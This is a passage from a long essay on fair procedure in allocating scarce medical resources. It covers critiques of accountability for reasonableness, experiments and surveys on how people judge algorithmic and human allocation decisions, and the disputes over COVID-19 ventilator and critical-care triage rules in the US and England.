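Daniels makes the stronger claim that the process makes decisions fair as well as legitimate. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid (2009) found him "remarkably unclear" about what kind of fairness he had in mind. She thinks the framework is best described as "constrained pure procedural justice", rather than as a standard case of Rawls's perfect, imperfect or pure procedural justice.

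The older labels fit accountability for reasonableness badly. Perfect and imperfect procedures both aim at an independently correct outcome, and Daniels turned to procedure because he had no principle precise enough to supply one. A pure procedure, such as a lottery, makes any result fair, but Daniels and Sabin do not accept just any result. If a committee published its reasons, heard appeals and then refused beds to members of one religion, the refusal would still be unfair. Their constraint on outcomes rules out such refusals, and any other result of the process counts as fair.

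In the two-bed case, the framework would make it fair for one hospital to rank patients by urgency and another to rank them by gain, provided both met the conditions. D would live at one hospital and die at the other, and neither would have wronged D. Defenders of the framework should accept this consequence, because it follows from admitting that justice does not settle which ranking to use.

A lottery is fair because every ticket has the same chance, but nothing so simple makes a committee's discussion fair. The four conditions of accountability for reasonableness give little guidance on who should take part in that discussion or how they should vote. Rid concluded that the conditions need more detail and some amendment before they can deliver a fair process. That seems right, and it is a bigger problem for the claim that the conditions make decisions fair than for the claim that they make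 them legitimate.

### Who counts as fair-minded

The best-known critic of the relevance condition is Alex Friedman, in *Beyond accountability for reasonableness* (2008). Heinrichs sets out three of Friedman's points. The first is that reasonable people disagree about which considerations are relevant. For example, whether a patient's age should count depends on whether one gives equal weight to lives, years of life, chances of living a full life, or what people have already invested in their lives. Each view has serious defenders, and some imply that age should not count.

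Agreeing on the considerations may not help much either, because people can disagree just as stubbornly about their weights. Suppose A, B, C and D all accept that urgency and gain are relevant. The hospital gives each patient a score, with a weight *w* on the risk of dying without a bed and the rest on the gain from having one:

score = *w* × risk + (1 − *w*) × gain

B gets a bed whatever the weight on risk, *w*. C has a risk of 80 and a gain of 39, while D has a risk of 95 and a gain of 35. D overtakes C when 15*w* is greater than 4(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above about 21 per cent, so the second bed goes to C at a weight of 20 per cent and to D at 22 per cent. The relevance condition excludes neither weight, and it is hard to imagine an argument among fair-minded people that would exclude either.

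Finally, Friedman argues that people also disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. Someone who believes in the sanctity of life may find it unreasonable to exclude that belief from a discussion of health care, while someone else finds it unreasonable to include it. Deciding which of them is fair-minded settles much of the dispute. Friedman would allow reasons of every kind, judge them on their merits, including consistency and plausibility, and involve the public more throughout. That avoids declaring some citizens unreasonable in advance, but it removes the framework's only filter on reasons, so a hospital would have to consider the case for allocating by social worth before rejecting it.

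Sigurd Lauridsen and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gave a different reason to doubt that the relevance condition is sufficient. If people still disagree after agreeing which reasons are relevant, the condition alone does not give the losing side grounds to accept the decision as legitimate. Badano worries that committees with a long list of relevant criteria and no rule for weighing them will settle such disagreements by intuition, and that nobody can easily tell honest intuition from habit or a drug company's influence.

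Badano wants to replace relevance with a stricter test, which requires decisions to follow principles that nobody could reject if everyone were seeking principles that others with the same aim could not reject. Daniels knew of such tests and, as Badano notes, called his own version "attenuated". Daniels had reason to choose a weaker test. D has grounds to reject ranking by gain, and A has grounds to reject ranking by urgency, which puts A last. If both can veto, the beds stay empty. Otherwise, someone has to judge whose complaint is stronger, which is the disagreement the process was supposed to handle.

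Part of Badano's case is also weaker for beds than for budgets. Badano objects to cost-effectiveness because it can let small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to one person. Ranking four patients by gain compares one person's claim with another's, such as B's 40 points with D's 35, and Badano accepts that a person may have to give way to someone with a stronger claim.

The critics are right that the relevance condition does not select a rule, but it does exclude some. Together with the publicity condition, it requires a hospital to state its weights publicly, so that people can challenge them. This is useful, though it is less than Daniels hoped for when he wrote of reasoning "that all can eventually agree is relevant".

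### A fifth condition

An institution could meet all four conditions and the same people could still win every argument. For this reason, Jennifer Gibson, Douglas Martin and Peter Singer, who studied priority-setting in hospitals, proposed a fifth condition called empowerment. It says that an institution should try to reduce differences in power among participants and give them real opportunities to contribute.

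Two committees that Daniels discussed in 2000 offer a little evidence that lay members are more effective when there are several of them. The cardiac committee had one lay member and the cancer committee had three, and the single lay member was less effective. Daniels thought anyone designing a fair procedure should take this seriously. Two committees cannot prove much, especially since they differed in other ways, but a lone patient among cardiologists would plausibly keep quiet most of the time.

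There is a good case for stating empowerment separately, even if it is arguably implicit in the requirement for appeals. Evaluators check what is on the list, and if empowerment were left off, a hospital could point to an appeals form that only its best-educated patients ever fill in. An appeals process that only confident people can use hardly meets the requirement.

### Fair reasons with unequal effects

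Heinrichs objects that the relevance condition examines the reasons that go into a decision, but a procedure can treat groups differently without using any reason that fair-minded people would reject. Research on algorithmic fairness has shown that this can happen because other information stands in for the attribute that the designers left out. None of the earlier critics made this objection central.

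One of his examples is an algorithm that chose American patients for extra care, using past health costs as its measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated the needs of people of colour, who were significantly sicker than white people with the same past costs. When the researchers used health itself as the measure, many more people of colour qualified.

His other example is an older American kidney allocation policy that involved no machine learning. It was designed to get the most quality-adjusted life years from each organ, so it favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Because most donors were white and tissue types vary between populations, people of colour received fewer transplants. Giving the match less weight partly corrects this disparity but reduces the total benefit. Fair-minded people could accept tissue matching as relevant without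 suspecting that it caused the disparity. They could likewise accept the use of creatinine in the MELD score without suspecting that it put many women too low on the liver list.

Heinrichs therefore wants the relevance condition to also require whoever chooses a criterion to measure its effects on different groups, which algorithms can help do. People tend to treat an algorithm as the hammer in his title, a tool for carrying out a principle they have already chosen, but they could also use it as the measuring tape, to see what effects the principle has. Pak-Hang Wong had proposed a related change to the publicity condition, under which institutions should explain in non-technical language whom an algorithm will affect and how.

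Daniels and Sabin can partly answer Heinrichs's criticism. In their 2008 update, they write that general considerations of justice constrain any decision, "such as the requirement that they not be discriminatory", and their appeals condition already allows for new evidence. A patient group with figures on kidney transplants could use both. But the hospital holds the data, and patients may not know to look for discrimination, so banning it does little good unless someone is required to check. Heinrichs is right about the duty to measure, though it fits into the framework more easily than his criticism suggests.

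People can also disagree about how to measure fairness. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was equally accurate for different ethnic groups, yet people of colour who did not reoffend were twice as likely to have been rated high-risk. Measures of fairness often conflict like this, and someone has to choose between them. Wong would use accountability for reasonableness to make that choice, so the framework depends on measurements that must themselves be chosen through something like it. Heinrichs also concedes that a tool can measure an inequality without showing that it is unjust, and that people who had no part in designing the tool may find that it measures the wrong thing.

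### When the reason is a model's output

Daniels and Sabin wrote for committees that could explain their refusals. Suppose the hospital tells C only that the model predicted a gain of 39 points from a bed for C and 40 for B. C cannot judge whether this output is relevant without knowing what the model predicts and how accurately. The "rationale" in the first two conditions therefore has to include the choice of target variable, the information the model uses, evidence that its predictions are accurate for patients like C, and the rule that turns predictions into a ranking. In light of Heinrichs, it should also include the measured effects on different groups. In Obermeyer's case, the fault was treating cost as need, and an explanation of an individual patient's score would have revealed it only if it mentioned that choice.

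The word "decision" also needs clarifying. An insurer that declines to cover a drug makes one decision and can publish one set of reasons for it. A hospital with a ranking model makes one decision when it adopts the model and another each time a bed comes free. It may also change the policy, perhaps without noticing, when engineers retrain the model on new data. Reasons for adopting a model do not automatically justify its later versions. The appeals condition calls for two separate rights, one to challenge one's own ranking and one to challenge the model.

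Daniels thought it an advantage that institutions could develop their reasons as they dealt with real cases, without stating their principles ahead of time. Software also removes this freedom, because a scoring formula needs its weights before it ranks the first patient. The hospital must choose 20 per cent or 22 per cent, and although it can revise the figure later, it cannot leave it vague. This makes the framework harder to satisfy but easier to check, because C and D can dispute a specific weight.

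A model trained on past committee decisions is the hardest case for the relevance condition, because its output means roughly that earlier committees would probably have refused this patient. D could reasonably ask why, and the hospital would have to find out.

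## What makes people accept a decision: experiments on fair procedures

If the hospital finds out exactly why someone else got the bed and can tell D, will D resent the refusal any less? Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, first with students and litigants and more recently with people whom an algorithm has turned down. They usually ask people to rate how fair a decision was. These ratings measure perceptions and can't settle whether the hospital had the standing to refuse D. The hospital still has good reason to care about them, because people who think a transplant service is unfair may stop cooperating with it, and some of them are potential donors.

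### Control and voice

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared trial procedures in the experiments behind their 1975 book on procedural justice. People in mock disputes tended to prefer a procedure in which each side presented its own case to one in which the judge ran the investigation, often even when they lost. To explain this, Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, which is influence over the evidence the decision-maker hears, from decision control, which is power over the verdict. They argued that people will let someone else decide as long as they can put their case, because doing so helps them get a fair result. A patient on a liver transplant waiting list has very little of either kind of control, because the patient cannot choose which blood tests go into a MELD score or who gets the liver.

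Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by six rules:

- consistency: it treats people alike, and does so over time;
- bias suppression: it keeps out the decision-maker's self-interest and prejudices;
- accuracy: it relies on good information;
- correctability: someone can put mistakes right;
- representativeness: it reflects the concerns of the people it affects;
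- ethicality: it respects ordinary moral standards.

An algorithm should do well on consistency, since it gives identical patients identical scores. MELD's use of creatinine failed on accuracy because it produced wrong estimates of many women's kidney function. Correctability, which Leventhal described as something people look for in a procedure, closely resembles Daniels and Sabin's appeals condition, though theirs is part of an argument about what an institution owes people.

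In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether voice makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can no longer affect the result. They set students a target for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. This second result conflicts with Thibaut and Walker's theory, which implies that voice is worthless once the result is settled. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of voice. The usual explanation for the rest is that people take a hearing as a sign of respect.

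People who think a procedure is fair also think better of its outcome, even when the outcome is bad for them. Psychologists call this broader pattern the fair process effect. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result itself seems fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on the procedure. They also found that procedure matters most to people who did badly. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cite consistent results from a meta-analysis by Linda Skitka and colleagues. A favourable outcome explained 24 per cent of the variation in people's satisfaction with a task, but only 7 per cent in their commitment to an organisation. So D might hate the refusal and still think reasonably well of the hospital.

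### When the outcome swamps the process

All this research concerned human decision-makers. In a lateraspect of the question, Wang and colleagues told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, that an algorithm would decide who earned a "Master" qualification, which brings better-paid work. The description of the algorithm varied in four ways: how much the organisation published about it, who had built it, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions case by case. Each worker also saw a table of error rates, which were either nearly equal across groups or very unequal (such as 10.7 per cent for women and 2.6 per cent for men). The researchers then passed or failed people at random.

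Failing lowered a worker's fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and seeing that the algorithm was biased lowered it by 0.40. The four features of the procedure had no significant effect on average, and together they explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. But openness made people judge the biased algorithm more harshly. That will disappoint a hospital that hopes to win people over by being open, though openness arguably had the right effect here, because a biased algorithm deserves a harsher judgement.

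Explanations did no better in a study in Germany, which used goods closer to the ones at issue here. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, had 929 people apply to a simulated AI for a kindergarten place, an allotment garden, a set of work tasks and a working-time arrangement, supposedly alongside 40 other applicants. Before the result, participants saw either no explanation, a short account of the factors the AI had weighed, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The explanations made no difference overall, but people who got what they had asked for gave higher ratings on everything, including the fairness of the procedure.

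Esch and colleagues found evidence that explanation had no effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find one. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with an effect and without one. Values below 1 favour no effect, and those for explanation were all about 0.003 or less. They had also expected a short explanation to help the people who lost, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld's work would suggest, but found evidence against that too.

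Those allocations were fictional, but some of the same researchers also ran a field experiment with real ones. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues studied 329 students in 39 university courses who were being assigned coursework topics. The allocation method was the same throughout, but some courses heard that the lecturer had decided and others that an AI had. Some also heard that the process was fair. Neither message changed how fair the students thought the process was, how much they trusted it, or how satisfied or outraged they felt. Students who got a topic they liked gave better ratings.

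The participants in these three experiments mostly just read or heard about the procedure, and none of them could argue with the decision-maker or appeal. Telling students that a process is fair is very different from letting them speak, and a coursework topic matters much less than a liver. The experiments therefore do not establish that people hardly care about procedure. The safer conclusion is that a hospital should not expect a paragraph of explanation to console D.

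### Being able to change the result

For *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people in 23 groups divide snacks in a laboratory and take them home. The snacks ranged from bags of crisps to five-dollar chocolate bars. Participants entered how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm from the website Spliddit worked out a division with certain mathematical guarantees. In a group of three or more, for instance, each person gets at least three quarters of the value they could have secured by sorting the goods into piles and choosing last. Participants rated the fairness of the division when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after the group had had a chance to change it.

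Explaining the algorithm's rules was not enough to persuade people that the result was fair. Showing them everyone's preferences beside the result made some people think it fairer and others think it less fair. One woman had wondered whether she received so much because of her sex, then saw that the other person had wanted different things. Others had been content until they saw that someone else had done better. Eight people disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness once they understood it. One of them had no objection to the rule when he read it, and disagreed only after seeing how unequal a division it could produce.

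The power to change the division had a more consistent effect. Only five of the 23 groups (22 per cent) used it, but every group thought the allocation fair afterwards. Seventeen people said trying out alternatives had shown them how few good ones there were. Many also valued the discussion, where they learned why someone wanted a particular item. If people have a real power to change a decision, they may be content even if they rarely use it.

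The study was small, and every group went through the stages in the same order with no comparison group, so people may just have come to like the result more as they talked. Patients also can't swap livers by agreement, as people can with chocolate bars. A, B, C and D could discuss the two beds at length without finding an arrangement that suited everyone. Exploring alternatives might carry over better than swapping. A transplant service could let a patients' organisation try different weights and see who would gain and who would lose. Some of its members might then accept that every rule leaves somebody out, and others might find a better rule.

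### Choosing a system before knowing the result

Procedure matters much more to people when they compare systems in advance. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two AI hiring systems, eight times each. The researchers independently randomized who made the decision, how often the system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and which safeguards it offered, so they could estimate how much each feature raised the probability that people would choose a system.

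| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of the AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| A human decides among those who pass AI screening, instead of the AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Applicants can appeal to a human | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human assessment from the start | +12.9 points |
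| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 points |

An explanation may have mattered so much here, but not in Germany, partly because the job seekers saw both systems side by side, so a missing safeguard stood out. The timing probably matters too. The job seekers did not know how either system would treat them, whereas the German participants gave their ratings just after winning or losing. Citizens judging a rule for their country's liver list are more like the job seekers, since few know whether they will ever need a liver, while a patient who has just missed one is more like the German participants. A fair procedure may therefore do more to win public support for a list than to comfort the people who are turned down.

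The experiment also bears on whether people value process for its own sake. If the job seekers wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more mistakes. But the value they placed on an appeal changed by less than three percentage points as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues rightly think this counts against a simple error-correction account, but the evidence is not decisive. Applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in an organisation that made so many mistakes, or they may have taken the offer of an appeal to mean that the system was better than its stated error rate. Even the most accurate system also rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so there were always mistakes for an appeal to correct.

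Instrumentalists such as Arneson can accept all of this without changing their view, because people can want something for its own sake without being owed it. But an instrumentalist who counts satisfying people's preferences as a good consequence now has a reason to offer appeals even where mistakes are rare.

### Adding a human

The job seekers' preference for a human decision-maker fits with other research on employment. In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. They found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair, trust them less, and are less attracted to organisations that use them. The reaction depends partly on how much of the decision the algorithm makes. Not everyone reacts this way, since the German students did not mind whether a lecturer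 or an AI had picked their topics.

People may object to machines partly because of what they assume a machine leaves out. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap shrank if litigants had a hearing before the AI and if its decisions were easier to interpret. Voice therefore seems to have some effect even when the listener is a machine. People favoured human judges mostly because they expected a more accurate result and a more thorough look at the case. If patients think the same way, evidence that a model is accurate might reassure them more than a friendly interface would.

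Giving a human the final say can also close the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 people. When a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, the gap disappeared among white and conservative participants and narrowed among Black liberals. It disappeared even when the human gave the case minimal scrutiny. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look respectable.

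Much of the public might think it fair for a hospital to have a doctor approve each of its model's rankings in a few seconds, and a hospital whose doctors examine every case properly might get the same approval rating. If people's sense of fairness does not depend on the amount of scrutiny, asking the public about an allocation system cannot establish whether its scrutiny is adequate.

### Accuracy or explanation

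The hospital described earlier had to choose between an opaque model that saved more lives and an explainable one that saved fewer. Some defenders of explanation assume that the public agrees with them. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) investigated this assumption in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, using seven studies with 2,475 people. They told participants that an AI is explainable if people can know how it reaches its decisions and describe this in non-technical terms. The table gives effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

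| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 170, US | Importance of explainability in 20 uses of AI, from parole to organising photos | Median of 4 out of 5, whether the AI decided or only advised |
| 1B | 258, US, representative | The same uses, with "understandable" in place of "explainable" | Mean of 3.70, higher for high stakes and scarce goods |
| 1C | 246, UK, representative | As in 1B | Mean of 3.68, with the same pattern |
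| 2 | 84, US | Five uses, with stakes and scarcity varied separately | High stakes raised importance by 0.33, scarcity by 0.19 |
| 3A | 261, US, representative | Importance for AIs that were 60 to 90 per cent accurate | At least 3.72 at every level, slightly lower for more accurate AIs |
| 3B | 112, US | A slider between accuracy and explainability | Preference for accuracy, stronger with high stakes (0.12) and scarcity (0.09) |
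| 3C | 1,344, US, representative | The same slider, but each person saw only one level of stakes and scarcity | Preference for accuracy, stronger with high stakes (0.06) and scarcity (0.03) |

The five uses in the later studies included allocating vaccines, sending rescuers after a hurricane and giving out standby seats on flights. People wanted an explanation more if the good was scarce or the stakes were high, provided that explanation didn't reduce accuracy. When it did, they tended to give up the explanation, and did so slightly more readily under the same conditions. These preferences can be consistent, because someone who might die without a vaccine has more reason to want an explanation and even more reason to want the right decision.

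The second half of the finding is much weaker than the first, at least for scarcity. Its effect was 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to zero. When Nussberger and colleagues ran a supplementary version that did not mention that scarcity could vary, scarcity no longer had a statistically significant effect, though stakes did. The general preference for accuracy held up in both slider studies, but the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, so many people must have leaned towards explanation.

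The slider also ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Hardly anyone would want a hospital to use the second. Transplant services face much smaller trade-offs. DynaMELD puts patients in the right order about half a per cent more often than MELD 3.0, so a person who preferred accuracy on the slider could reasonably keep MELD 3.0 because anyone can check its formula.

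Two British citizens' juries, reported by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues in 2021, considered more realistic options. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days discussing three AI systems, the most accurate of which was the hardest to explain. For the two medical cases, including matching donated kidneys to patients, the jurors favoured accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as highly. One reason was that an explanation helps people do better in future, which is useful to a rejected job applicant but much less useful to a patient with a failing liver. They also thought that explanations help people find and correct bias, which is as relevant to allocating livers as to hiring, since MELD disadvantaged women.

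The jurors' preference for accuracy in medicine deserves more weight than the slider results because the jurors had days to think and hear objections. But thirty-six people is a small group, and choosing the more accurate way to match a kidney does not settle what goal the matching should serve.

### Asking the public about livers

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 people in the UK online about using AI to allocate livers. They found that 69.2 per cent considered this acceptable, compared with 84.3 per cent for AI in medicine generally. Most respondents expected AI to be less biased (82 per cent) and more consistent (89 per cent) than humans. Most also thought it less likely to consider the nuances of a case (73.3 per cent), and 61.6 per cent agreed that it would dehumanise health care. Concern about dehumanisation was the strongest predictor of finding AI unacceptable.

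Respondents divided 100 points among the qualities they wanted in a decision-maker, and gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Asked how to build the AI system, 40.7 per cent preferred training it on past human decisions, 34.9 per cent preferred giving it explicit objectives, and the rest were neutral. Most wanted priority to depend on factors such as urgency, likely survival, years of life gained and youth, and most thought a patient's criminal record, contribution to society and gender were irrelevant. These answers were nearly the same whether respondents pictured a committee or an AI applying the criteria. This is mildly encouraging for Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition, but agreeing on a list of criteria is easier than agreeing on their weights, and the survey did not establish how people would weigh urgency against survival.

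The 69.2 per cent figure comes from a question that did not compare AI with a human committee. The researchers deliberately left out that comparison because they thought it would skew the answers against AI. Many respondents might have chosen the committee if they could, given how strongly the American job seekers preferred a human decision. In the same survey, 87.2 per cent wanted a committee to be able to overrule the AI. The survey therefore gives much stronger support to an AI that works under a committee than to one that works alone.

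The question about donation matters more in practice. Most respondents (72.7 per cent) disagreed that AI allocation would make them less likely to donate their organs, but 10.5 per cent agreed. That is only about 18 people, some of whom might never have donated, and survey answers are a poor guide to what people's families will decide in a hospital. Still, an actual 10 per cent fall in donations could easily cause more deaths than a better model would prevent. Even someone who judges allocation purely by its results should want to know how the public will react before changing the system.

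Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues suggest that such support, if other studies confirmed it, would give the use of AI "democratic legitimacy", but support alone does not establish this. Lazar's account gives the community's authorisation an important role, but people have to know what they are authorising, and these respondents had read only a short explanation. A rule that wrongs a minority is also unfair even if the majority approves of it.

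A citizens' jury is better informed, but no one elected its members or gave them authority over waiting lists. Opposition may be more informative than support, because if most people rejected an allocation system after hearing the arguments for it, the service running it could hardly claim to have the community's authorisation.

### Acceptance without influence

Administrators could exploit these findings. The students in the 1990 experiment thought a decision was fairer after giving an opinion, even though the opinion could not affect it. A hospital might therefore reduce complaints without treating patients any better, by holding hearings that never change anything and having a doctor sign off on each ranking without reading it.

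The snack experiment shows how an algorithm might add to the problem. Once participants could see how their own preferences had led to the result, 12 blamed any unfairness on the people who had entered the preferences, not on the algorithm. One thought people had accepted the result because there was nobody to blame. Seven found it hard to say they were unhappy when they had done well according to the numbers on the screen. Lee and colleagues regard this as a drawback of explanation, and it could be worse in a hospital. A patient who feels too ill to wait may struggle to dispute a score that corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death, even if the score is wrong for patients like them.

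Officials can also exploit this deference. Nussberger and colleagues mention a case in which Covid vaccines went to administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The people responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula written by hand.

A hearing seems worth having even if it changes nothing. If D's family feel better after talking to the doctor, that is a real benefit, and the doctor has not wronged them by listening, as long as the doctor is honest that the bed has gone. If the hospital lets them believe they might still get it, it is using the hearing to manage them. Complaints are also one of the main ways an institution discovers that its rule is faulty, so a hospital that soothes people out of complaining leaves the fault in place for the next patient.

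People can also cooperate with a system without approving of it. The American job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5 on average, but rated the legitimacy of the practice at 2.85. About 8 per cent intended to apply even though they doubted that the practice was legitimate. Wang and colleagues warn employers not to treat the number of applications as a sign of acceptance. The warning applies even more strongly to a national liver list, because a patient who distrusts it has nowhere else to apply.

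A transplant service's own records would show better than a satisfaction survey whether its patients have any real influence. The service could count how often a hearing led it to correct a patient's data, change a ranking or revise the rule. A good system should make few mistakes, so it is not obvious how high this count should be, but a service that heard hundreds of patients and never changed anything would need to explain why.

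## The disputes over ventilator triage protocols

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in many countries expected to run short of ventilators every night. They needed a triage protocol, a written rule for ranking patients when there is not enough treatment for all. Many American hospitals borrowed one from the University of Pittsburgh, where the intensive-care doctor Douglas White had turned a 2009 framework into a model policy that anyone could download. Suresh's *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?* reports that hundreds of hospitals had adopted the policy or were doing so. The North Carolina Healthcare Association's *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020) adapted it for the whole state.

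Few American hospitals are known to have formally refused anyone a ventilator under such a protocol, so the disputes were mostly about the written rules rather than decisions made under them. Most of the people who objected did not know whether they would ever need a ventilator, but some could tell from the rules where they would rank if they did.

### One patient in the Pittsburgh protocol

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) assigns each patient points on two criteria and gives priority to the patients with the fewest points.

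| Points | Organ failure now (SOFA score) | Life expectancy if the patient recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 6 | – |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | Under five years |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | – |
| 4 | 12 or more | Under one year |

The total runs from 1 to 8. A hospital can rank patients by their points, or sort them into a red group (1 to 3 points), an orange group (4 or 5) and a yellow group (6 to 8). At least twice a day, its leaders decide how far down the list they can provide ventilators. The policy excludes nobody in advance, so a patient with 8 points still gets a ventilator if there are enough.

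Suppose E is a 58-year-old bus driver with pneumonia and advanced heart failure. E's SOFA score of 8 adds 2 points. The doctors expect E to live about three years after recovering, which adds 2 more. E's total of 4 points falls in the orange group. F is 70, with a SOFA score of 11 and no other serious illness. F has 3 points, which falls in the red group, and gets priority over E despite being more likely to die in hospital.

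Red patients take all but one of the ventilators. The candidates for the last one are E and G, who is 39 and has 5 points. If the hospital ranks by points, E gets it. If it ranks by colour, E and G are tied at orange, and the first tie-breaker is age, in four bands (12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75), so G gets it. The policy also recommends favouring people who are vital to the acute care response. Points matter again only if patients are still tied after that, and a lottery settles any remaining ties. White's policy treats points and colours as equally reasonable and leaves the choice to "institutional preferences", but E gets the ventilator only if the hospital chooses points.

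A triage officer, an experienced critical-care doctor who is not treating E, makes the decision. This separation is meant to keep the decision objective and spare E's own doctor from choosing between E and a stranger. A nurse and an administrator help if the hospital can spare them. The team tries to decide within 90 minutes of someone recognising that E may need a ventilator. The triage officer and E's doctor then agree on who will tell E.

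Patient E can appeal only on the ground that the triage team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker, and the team responds by recalculating. E cannot argue that three years of life should count as much as thirty. It is unclear whether E could dispute the three-year prognosis, because that is a doctor's judgement rather than a calculation. If E were already on a ventilator and the team wanted to withdraw it, a separate committee of at least three people would hear the appeal, but it would also have to reject any objection to the framework itself.

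The suggested committee members are senior managers, lawyers, ethicists and off-duty triage officers. In *Procedural justice and egalitarian principles for rationing decisions in the COVID-19 crisis* (2020), Supady, Bode and colleagues drew on Daniels's four conditions to argue that triage committees should be more like courts, making their decisions in public and including lay members, as juries do.

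### The American disability complaints

Alabama's 2010 criteria were much blunter. They told hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with some kinds of intellectual or cognitive disability, according to the Center for Public Representation, an advocacy group. Two other disability organisations complained to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) reports that the criteria named "profound mental retardation" and "moderate to severe dementia", and also seemed to allow hospitals to exclude people by age.

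Alabama had issued new guidelines that February, but the old criteria were still on some state web pages, and it was unclear whether any of them still applied. On 8 April the state agreed to take them down and say publicly that they were not in effect. The main complaint was about the reasons Alabama used, but there was also a failure of publicity, because people with dementia could read a rule that excluded them and had no way to tell whether it was in force.

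The complaint against Pennsylvania concerned ranking instead of exclusion, because the state's guidelines listed particular impairments that would lower a patient's priority. Advocates complained on 3 April, and the state had rewritten the guidelines by 16 April, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020). The new version replaced the list with individual assessments based on medical evidence. Tennessee settled in June, the office's fourth settlement with a state, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020). The Tennessee complaint was one of nearly a dozen from the same coalition, according to DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020).

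Utah's August settlement went furthest. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) lists the changes. The state stopped counting long-term life expectancy and stopped penalising patients who would need a ventilator for longer. It protected people who arrive with their own ventilator from having a hospital give it to someone else. It also told doctors to adjust their scoring tool where a disability would distort the result.

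That last change deals with a defect in SOFA. Part of the score comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures alertness partly by whether the patient talks sensibly. Someone who has never been able to speak loses four points on that scale while fully awake, which adds two points to the SOFA score. In Pittsburgh's bands, those two points can turn a 5 into a 7 and move the patient down a step, even though the patient is no more likely to die.

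The objections to Alabama's list and to the scoring tool are strong even for someone who judges triage only by how many patients survive. An intellectual disability does not in itself make a ventilator less likely to work, so a hospital that followed the list would sometimes have passed over the patient with the better chance. Fair-minded people could take either side, however, on the objection to using life expectancy. Someone who wants to save the most years of life has a reason to prioritize a patient expected to live thirty years over one expected to live three, and a disability advocate has a reason to refuse, since many disabilities shorten life.

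The Office for Civil Rights settled that question in Utah through "early complaint resolution", in which officials mediate between the parties without deciding whether anyone broke the law. Advocates won a change that E would welcome, but the wider public had no more say in the new rule than in the old one. None of the settlements with Alabama, Pennsylvania and Utah included a finding of liability, so they did not establish whether counting life expectancy was illegal. A federal rule announced four years later covers crisis standards of care, as Disability Scoop's *Feds Bar Disability Discrimination In Health Care* (2024) reports.

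### Five days in England

NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* on intensive care, published on 20 March 2020, told hospitals to assess every adult for frailty on admission, whatever their age, with the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), and people score higher as they need more help with daily life. NICE's flowchart led straight to critical care only for patients scoring below 5.

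A healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability may score 6 on the Clinical Frailty Scale because they need help with shopping, money and washing. Researchers had developed and tested the scale on older people, for whom needing such help is often a sign that the body is failing. DSRF-UK, a Down's syndrome charity, objected that nobody had validated the scale for predicting whether adults with learning disabilities would survive critical care, and asked NICE to consult specialists. Lawyers threatened to take NICE to court.

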